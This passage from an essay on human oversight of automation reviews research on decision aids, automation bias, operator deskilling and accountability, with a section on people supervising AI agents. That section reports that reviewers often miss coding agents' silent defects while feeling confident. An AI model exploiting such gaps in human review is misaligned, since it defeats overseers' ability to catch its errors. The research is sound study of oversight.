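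In another version, the user can predict in 70 per cent of cases whether they would solve the problem alone, and consults the aid only when they expect to fail. Together they are right about 74 per cent of the time, even though the user knows nothing about the aid's weaknesses. So a user who knows their own limits can also make the combination more accurate than either the user or the aid alone.

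Lehner and colleagues think that designers should assume users can't tell an aid's good advice from bad unless there is strong evidence that they can. They argue that a user who could tell would be outperforming a more accurate problem solver, the aid, before even starting on the problem. This argument is persuasive if the user and the aid have the same data. It is much less persuasive if an operator can hear a pump knocking and the aid has no data on the sound, because she can then know that the advice is wrong without being the better diagnostician.

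They also cite an experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked could improve performance dramatically. This suggests that a plant should show operators where the aid tends to fail, such as during start-up, before asking them to judge individual recommendations.

### An operator who checks an automatic detector

Designers can also change which mistakes reach the operator. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, model an automatic detector that watches a process and a person who investigates when it sounds an alarm, both working from noisy evidence. They use signal detection theory, which describes a detector by its sensitivity (how well its evidence separates faults from normal operation) and its criterion (how much evidence it needs before it sounds the alarm). Lowering the criterion catches more faults but causes more false alarms.

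Designers usually set the criterion where the detector works best alone, but Sorkin and Woods show that this is not the best setting for the detector and the person together. In an invented example, 1,000 checks include 10 faults, and a missed fault costs 20 times as much as a needless shutdown. On its strict setting, the detector sounds for 6 of the faults and 40 of the fault-free checks. On its sensitive setting, it sounds for 9 of the faults and 200 of the fault-free checks. An unhurried operator confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones. The table gives the total cost, counting a needless shutdown as 1.

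| Setting | Alarms | Cost, detector alone | Cost, with unhurried operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 46 | 120 | 96 |
| Sensitive | 209 | 220 | 58 |

The strict setting is better if the detector shuts down the plant automatically, but the sensitive one is better if an operator checks each alarm. However, 209 alarms may be too many to check properly. If the operator is so busy that she confirms only half of the real ones, the cost on the sensitive setting rises to 130, which is worse than the strict detector with no operator. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend considering the operator's workload when setting the detector.

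The operator's evidence may be partly correlated with the detector's. If the same dirty sensor misleads both, she will confirm more of the false alarms and her checks will be worth less. People may also be poor at combining the alarm with their own evidence. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people adjust towards the aid's diagnosis, but by less than they should.

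An operator who only investigates alarms can't catch a fault that the detector misses. On the strict setting, she can find at most 6 of the 10 faults. She removes false alarms, which is useful, but the gap-filling argument holds only if she also notices faults that nobody programmed the detector to find. To do that, she needs time to look at the plant when no alarm is sounding.

### Experts against simple formulas

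Most of the evidence on whether people add anything to a formula comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well simple statistical formulas and people, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the people had.

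*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the later studies of health and behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than people on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

These formulas were far from complete models. Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, shows how crude they can be. An "improper" model puts a few measurements on a common scale and adds them up, using weights that nobody has optimised. The weights can all be equal, or an analyst can infer them from a judge's past predictions. The table shows the correlation between different predictions and the results in five studies, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

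| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula copied from the judge | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses by a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

A formula copied from a judge did better than that judge in every row, apparently because it applied the judge's approach consistently. This favours aids that imitate operators. Averaging over past actions can discard a good reason that no sensor recorded, but it also discards the effects of fatigue and distraction.

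A formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with students' success, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's. A dean dismissed the formula by saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replies that much of the remaining variation may be unpredictable for anyone. The result is a serious problem for the argument that people supply what a model lacks, because the formula left out most of what determines a student's success and the committee still did worse.

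Dawes thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. A kiln operator could similarly enter "clinker surging" into the aid and let the aid weigh it. The plant would then use what she knows without relying on her to decide when it outweighs the other readings.

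People can also fill gaps in the objective without deciding each case. When officials in Denver disagreed about a new police bullet, two researchers asked them which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate every bullet on each. The officials could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. The winning bullet was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury. Only eight bullets were not clearly worse than another bullet, and Dawes notes that any weights would have picked one of those eight. Much of the gain therefore came from rating the qualities separately, and the accountant and chemist who disagree about the tank could try this too.

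These results only partly apply to continuous control. Grove and colleagues' review excluded non-human outcomes such as the weather, and the studies mostly concerned single predictions, whereas a kiln operator acts, watches and corrects. Dawes's formulas also work best when a rise in any one measurement shifts the prediction in the same direction, whatever the other measurements are. In Peray and Waddell's kiln rules, when oxygen is low, the operator cuts fuel if the back end is at a normal temperature but adds fuel if it is cold. A simple sum of the measurements could not reproduce those rules, though it might still estimate how likely a ring is.

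Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases per measurement before they beat equal weights. With ten measurements, that means at least 150 cases, and few plants will have that many for any serious fault. Equal weights need no past cases, but somebody must still know which measurements matter, and nobody knows that for an unforeseen fault.

### When to trust an operator's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. They agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that a person can notice and that have a stable link to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

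Their best case for premise 3 concerns nurses who look after newborn babies. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses clearly knew something that the literature lacked, but that knowledge could be made explicit, and the researchers used the cues to train new nurses.

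Routine kiln control probably meets both conditions fairly well. The flame and the clinker give real information, and an operator sees the effects of thousands of adjustments, though often hours later. She does not get that practice with rare faults. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of experienced firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. They call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. An operator may therefore be excellent at holding the burning zone steady but have no skill in dealing with a flooded cooler.

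The operator cannot tell from her own confidence which situation she is in. Kahneman and Klein regard confidence as a poor guide because it often reflects how well the evidence fits together, even if the evidence is flimsy. Premise 4 is therefore the weak point of the argument, since an operator who overrides the aid whenever she feels certain may do so most firmly where she has no skill.

Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his hunches come true. A kiln operator who cuts production whenever she suspects a ring has a similar problem, because every uneventful night will seem to confirm her suspicion, and after ten years she could be very confident but no better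 at recognising rings.

But she may not need to diagnose the fault. Kahneman and Klein say that recognising an abnormal situation is a mark of real expertise, and they think experts are better at this than at judging their own hunches. An operator who has watched normal clinker for years may see that something is wrong even if she has never met the cause. If she can then slow the kiln cheaply and call for help, the unequal costs work in her favour. This is a stronger reason to keep her than the claim that she will know what to do.

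Rare faults are difficult for algorithms too. Kahneman and Klein say that building an algorithm requires an adequate list of variables, a measurable result to predict, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Neither an algorithm nor an operator can learn much from a fault that has happened only twice. Simulators can give both more examples, but only of faults that somebody has thought of.

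### Experiments that combine people and AI

More recent research directly measures how well people and AI perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

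| Comparison | $g$ |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first result without telling managers that removing the operator might have helped more. The person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems, so these results mostly concern people in the loop.

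Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same experiment. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so in every 100 reviews they rejected four more of the AI's right answers than of its wrong ones. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the results, but the experiments did not isolate this ability.

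Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think it may work better to divide the task in advance and give the AI only the parts it is clearly better at. In the only three experiments that tried this, the combination was ahead by 0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance.

For a control room, the most important limit is that each experiment needed a task that the person and the AI could each do alone, which excludes work that only the two together can do. The tests were also short, and some estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images. If an operator's main contribution is to prevent one disaster in 10,000 decisions, a test of that length would almost certainly include no such case and would record only her everyday mistakes. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor prediction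 for any particular plant.

AI has improved a great deal since 2023 and is now likely to outperform people in more tasks. The experiments found losses in tasks where it did. The argument for keeping an operator therefore needs to rely more on what she can see that the aid cannot, and less on her being better at the same task.

### Overrides by judges and caseworkers

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, points out that experiments with paid online participants fail to capture what real decision makers know. Field studies of professionals avoid that problem, but the recent ones here come from courts and public services, where feedback is much slower than on a kiln.

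*Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. If the recommendations had been right 95 per cent of the time in a two-way choice, at least 25 of the 30 rejections in every 100 cases would have been mistakes. But it is hard to give such a figure for a risk score, because a defendant whom the judge detains has no chance to miss a court date, and the judge may have goals that the score leaves out.

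The paper also describes a 2025 study of 62 judges in which a subset did better than the algorithm. It suggests that these judges may be better at picking out relevant signals from additional information, which would mean that premises 3 and 4 hold only for some people. Some of the 62 judges could also have done better by luck, so anyone choosing operators this way would need to check that the same people did better on new cases.

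People may also add prejudice. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing found that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Black defendants received longer sentences, which *Man and machine* describes as a possible sign of bias against them. A judge's override can therefore reflect information that the algorithm lacks and still make the decision worse.

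*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial of algorithmic support for child protection workers, and describes a "pattern of suboptimal human overrides" in earlier research. The trial measures suspected maltreatment from hospital records, which is useful because a hospital can record an injury whether or not a caseworker decided to investigate the family. A plant could similarly judge overrides by later equipment inspections that take place regardless of what the operator decided.

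*Discretion in the Loop* recommends assigning students to advisers at random, to separate the adviser's effect from the algorithm's, and recording both the algorithm's output and how advisers used it. A plant needs such records for each operator. Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 recommendations from an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time. One rejects 30 wrong recommendations and 19 right ones, a net gain of 11 correct decisions. The other rejects 20 wrong ones and 76 right ones, a net loss of 56. Together they have a net loss of 45, and a manager who saw only that figure might stop both from overriding the aid.

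## Whether supervision weakens the ability to intervene

An operator whose overrides help the plant this year may be less useful in five years, because a job spent mostly watching can weaken her ability to intervene. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for this concern, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. Whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate stays with the operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Operators also lose skill at running the process while the automatic system runs it. They have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have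 less. She concludes that automation gives the operator a task that is only possible for someone who is already controlling the process.

These steps need separate evidence, because an operator could be alert but have forgotten how to run the kiln, or know how to run it but not be paying attention.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge takes Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, to show that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

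Complacency can weaken supervision as well as boredom. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, people grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. Giving a bored operator more tasks may therefore keep her awake without making her monitor the controller.

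Bainbridge argues that monitoring has to be left to alarms. But somebody must notice when the alarm system itself fails, and a panel full of flashing red lights confuses people. An automatic controller can also hide a fault from a simple alarm by compensating for it. Suppose mineral scale builds up on the heated tank's coil while a controller holds the water at 60 °C. The controller opens the valve from 50 per cent to 56, then 75, and the temperature reading stays the same. The water starts to cool only once the coil has lost half its heating power and the valve is fully open. An operator turning the valve by hand would probably have noticed the fault much earlier.

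An alarm on the valve position would reveal the scale earlier, but cold inflow also opens the valve, to 56 per cent at 10 °C. If the engineer sets the alarm at 60 per cent to avoid false alarms on cold days, it will sound only after the coil has lost a sixth of its power.

Another remedy is to insert known errors into a system's output and give overseers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. It would measure overseers' attention much better than counting approvals does. But they report no trial of it, and they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into a performance score. Bainbridge had already rejected a cruder version, in which the computer deliberately fails more often, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

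Planted faults could also teach the operator to assume that faults are not real. If one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous and the plant inserts an error into one in every 100, she will see about 100 planted errors for each dangerous recommendation. This does little harm if she only has to reject bad advice, but planted alarms could do a lot of harm because she might respond slowly to a real one.

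### Following a prompt against the instruments

An aid can also distract operators from instruments they are still supposed to read. The best-known test of this is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge left its normal range or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an aid that prompted them to press the right button. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a prompt six times and gave a wrong prompt six times. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always correct.

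| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In Skitka and colleagues' study, students with the aid did better overall than those without it. The paper sums up the result as people without the aid outperforming those with it, which is true of the events for which the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid handled about 11 more events correctly when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop helping once it failed in about one event in five. These figures count every event equally, but in a plant, an aid is most likely to miss the events that its designer never foresaw,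 and those could do far more harm than the rest.

Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Too much faith in the aid does not seem to explain the errors, since the students thought, on average, that it detected only 81 per cent of events, when it detected 94 per cent.

Professional pilots have made mistakes similar to the students'. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, which is another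 reason to prefer a note written during the shift to an explanation given the next day.

Skitka tested several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Three made no significant difference: telling students that they must verify every prompt, showing the word "Verify" beside each prompt, and adding a second person. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. That is a useful gain for a few minutes of training, but the training did not reduce the number of events they missed.

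Accountability may help, but it is hard to impose. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having people record their own judgement before they see the advice, so that the advice cannot anchor them. They cite earlier research for this but report no test of their own. The main drawback is that it takes time, as any independent check does. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Recording a judgement first also helps little with events that the aid misses, because nothing prompts the operator to make one. A plant could address this by asking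 operators to describe the state of the kiln at fixed times, before the aid displays its own assessment.

### Skill after months with an aid

Long-term studies of skill are harder to run than short simulator studies, and the most discussed recent one comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the software, they turned it on or off depending on the date of the examination.

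In the three months before they began using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done with the software off. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

But the software was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. Detection with the software on was 25.3 per cent, also below the original 28.4, although chance could explain that gap. Detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest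 rates, as one would expect if luck had helped them in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as generating a hypothesis, not settling it, in their reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) and others.

If the decline was real, it may not have been a loss of skill, since three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to the software became less motivated and less focused without it, a problem that extra practice would do little to fix.

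*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of similar software. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 30.0 per cent after it was removed, with no significant change for either experienced or inexperienced doctors. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change.

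Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors knew that the software was gone, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days and may have made less effort on the days without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the software is removed. A control room is more like the Polish case, because operators usually take over from the controller for an hour or a day, and rarely for good.

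Early use of an aid might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with such software later performed better, but the study included only six people.

### Manual spells and simulators

The usual remedy for declining skill is practice. Bainbridge proposes that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and van de Sande and colleagues want doctors to work regularly with the AI off. In a plant, the cost of this practice is easy to estimate. If a controller cuts fuel costs by 4 per cent, as at the Mokra cement plant, and the operator runs the kiln by hand for one hour in eight, the plant loses about half a percentage point of that saving. Manual control also adds some risk of poor clinker.

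The Polish study raises a problem for this remedy. After the software was introduced, it was off in 47 per cent of examinations. That is far more unaided work than any plant would schedule, yet unaided detection still fell. Either the fall had another cause or unaided practice does not prevent it.

Periods of manual control also mostly give practice in normal operation, because no manager will let operators practise on a kiln when something is going wrong. Simulators can provide practice with abnormal conditions. Bainbridge thinks that a very simple one is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, and that still pictures of the control panel can teach some kinds of fault finding. Operators who must recognise a fault from changes over time need a simulator that shows those changes, and those who need fast, accurate reactions need an expensive, realistic one.

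Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies for solving unforeseen faults with whatever information is available. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation. Training may also cost the most where automation works best, because operators who rarely intervene get the least practice on the job.

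### Taking over when something is wrong

An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one tends to make it swing around the target. To warm the heated tank by 5 °C, a practised operator opens the valve slightly and waits about an hour. Somebody out of practice sees a rise of only 1 °C after five minutes, opens the valve further, and later has to close it when the water gets too hot. If the tank also has a fault, she cannot easily tell which swings come from the fault and which from her own corrections.

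To intervene, a supervisor needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor called to a tank that will overflow in five minutes because its outlet is blocked has to act on much less information.

There is less evidence on whether supervision weakens the ability to intervene than on automation bias. The students in Skitka's experiment pressed every button themselves, and the Polish doctors held the camera throughout, so neither group took over from a machine. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite aviation research in which heavy automation reduced pilots' manual skills. Bainbridge cites Ephrath and Young, who observed that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

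Ephrath and Young also found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests a remedy of moving tasks between person and machine as the workload changes. The operator would do more by hand when things are quiet, to stay informed and in practice, and the computer would do more when she is busy. In a study by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was also controlling by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was on.

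Operators who choose when to use the computer may rely on it less when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Switching tasks to the computer automatically could correct this, but the computer would have to measure the operator's workload as it changes. The operator also has to know at every moment which tasks are hers, or she and the computer may each leave a task, such as adjusting a valve, to the other.

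Some processes can fail within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. For these, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

### Checking decisions that people could not make

Bainbridge has another objection to supervision, which applies even when the operator is alert and well practised. Managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then ask her to check that it is making them well, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. The computer considers more factors than she can, and does so faster, so she cannot follow its decisions as it makes them. If the managers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, she also has no good reason to prefer her own answer when the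 two differ.

The argument is convincing if checking a decision means working out whether it was the best one. But checking can be much easier than deciding, and it need not require better judgement than the computer's. A grid operator who could never find the best switching plan among millions can still calculate whether a proposed plan overloads a line. The tank's operator can put a second thermometer in the water to find out whether the controller's thermometer is stuck.

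Bainbridge allows for this when she says that an operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions are "acceptable". But some good decisions look unacceptable. If a kiln optimiser finds an unusual combination of fuel and fan speed that works, an operator who judges it by what she has seen before will reject it, and the plant will lose the improvement it bought the optimiser for. If she accepts every unusual decision because the computer is better at the task than she is, she will also accept its mistakes. Engineers can avoid this problem by setting measurable limits beforehand, such as a maximum temperature, but a computer can check those too.

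The plant could instead make the computer's reasoning easier to follow. Bainbridge points out that the computer would then have to use methods the operator can follow, at a speed the operator can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. The fuzzy kiln controller comes close to this because its rules are in the operators' own words. A neural network's reasoning would be hard to follow even if the network ran slowly.

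### People supervising AI agents

Many office workers now supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to this work and conclude that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on earlier studies and present no new data on this.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument with 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not catch. People readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence of a defect. In earlier interviews, one user of such tools said, "Once I know it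 is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

A better display may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

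These experiments show how people check an agent's work, but they do not measure how months of checking affect those people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on how people oversee AI in real settings as only beginning. Many companies already depend on this oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74 per cent of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

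### Harms from the role and harms from the design

Some of these failures would happen however the supervisor's job was designed, and others come from bad design. The scaled coil belongs to the second group, because a display of the valve position would reveal it. So does the silent defect in an agent's code, at least if a better test would make it visible. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Good design can also reduce how much people have to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39 per cent of its work and the other 30 per cent.

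An operator who intervenes once a year practises only once a year, however good her display is. Bainbridge suspects that people remember information better when they have to think about it, so a clearer display may even teach her less about the process. An operator who handles alarms all day gets plenty of practice, but often because the automation works badly.

Supervising an automated process can also deprive operators of practice they want. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. The managers may have had good reasons to object, such as product quality, but they were stopping the operators from doing roughly what she recommends.

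The Polish doctors performed every examination and Skitka's students pressed every button, so neither group was supervising in this sense. Their performance still seems to have suffered when the aid was off or wrong. Requiring people to carry out each action therefore does not guarantee that they stay attentive, and a plant that keeps its operators in the loop to maintain their attention should occasionally test them without the aid.

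Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, designers can avoid the takeover problem by having the system shut itself down. In the heated tank, for example, the system could close the steam valve and inlet until somebody arrives. But an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and stopping a cement kiln is expensive. The operators who most need to be able to take over are therefore those whose process cannot be stopped safely or cheaply. If that process also runs well for months at a time, they will get that ability only from scheduled and funded practice.

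## Who has final authority and who answers for the outcome

Even after all that practice, a plant could find that its controller makes better decisions than its operators. It might still keep a person in charge because somebody has to answer for harm, because the people affected are owed a human decision, or because a choice between values needs someone entitled to make it. None of these reasons requires the person to be more accurate than the controller, so poor joint performance by the two does not refute them. But each reason depends on other assumptions, which may not hold for an operator's job.

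### Someone to answer for harm

Suppose a surge of hot clinker floods a kiln's cooler and injures a worker. Somebody should explain what happened, compensate the worker and, if there was negligence, accept a penalty. The kiln's control program cannot do these things, so defenders of human authority conclude that a person must have the final say over it.

The conclusion goes too far. Both the company that runs the kiln and the supplier can compensate the worker, whether or not anyone approved the controller's last action. The argument for blaming the operator in particular also depends on the assumption that she had enough control to deserve it.

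The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls cases where that assumption fails *moral crumple zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone takes the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technological system. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

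Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over from the automation in a confusing situation with almost no warning.

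MIT Technology Review draws a parallel with a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose phone had distracted her, but not Uber, even though the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

Elish's cases are good evidence that blame can be misplaced, but she chose them as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. The people in them also deserved some blame. The safety driver's job was to watch the road, and she failed to do it. But it is unfair to treat her failure as the whole explanation, because Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself.

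An operator can also have full authority but not enough information to use it. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, describes the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot chose an autopilot mode that unexpectedly started a climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back. This switched the automatic throttle to a mode that did not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed, and the aircraft hit a seawall. According to the accident report, the causes were expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan accepts that more training might help but asks whether the system had become too complex for busy people to understand.

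People may also judge someone who decides for others more harshly when things go wrong. In Aiyer and colleagues' heart-operation case, a failed operation lowered ratings of the decision more when a physician had made it than when the patient had. Like the physician, an operator usually decides for other people.

A more practical argument is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Formally naming an operator as responsible may therefore settle who is to blame without improving safety.

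It would be fairer to match responsibility to control. The operator would answer for what she did with the evidence she had, the managers for her workload and training, and the supplier for faults it knew about but did not disclose. Sheridan wants system developers to have clear guidelines that allocate authority and responsibility in advance. Such guidelines are most useful for the murky cases he describes, such as unusual weather the software was not quite designed for, because a broken part is usually easy to identify afterwards.

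### A decision by a person, or by someone entitled to make it

Some people think that anyone whose life is seriously affected by a decision is owed a human decision-maker. They argue that a person can listen to reasons and recognise an unusual case, and that being sorted by a formula is disrespectful even if the formula is accurate. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation reflects a similar concern by limiting solely automated decisions about individuals.

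This argument assumes that the human actually considers each case. Someone who approves 200 recommendations an hour gives the people affected very little consideration, and many of them might prefer a more accurate program with a right of appeal to a person. The argument also barely applies to the processes discussed here. When the decision is about how to run a kiln, there is no person whose case needs a hearing. A grid operator who must cut power to one of two districts does affect people, but only as members of a district, and nobody expects the operator to hear from each household first.

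That operator is also choosing between values, which raises the question of legitimacy. If one district has more homes with electric heating and the other has a factory that takes days to restart, measurements of the grid cannot determine which should lose power. The people harmed by the decision can reasonably ask who had the right to make it. A program has no such right of its own, so by this argument a person or public body with proper authority must decide.

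The operator may not have that authority either. Nobody elected her, and her employer may have hired her for her knowledge of power lines. A regulator could set the priorities in public beforehand and let a program apply them, which would arguably be more legitimate than letting whoever is on shift choose. Similarly, when the accountant and the chemist disagree about the heated tank, their manager can settle the price of steam once without approving every turn of the valve.

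The legitimacy argument therefore mostly supports having people over the loop to set and revise the goals. It supports having an operator in the loop only when a conflict arises that nobody settled beforehand and there is no time to ask. Even then, she needs instructions on whose interests to put first.

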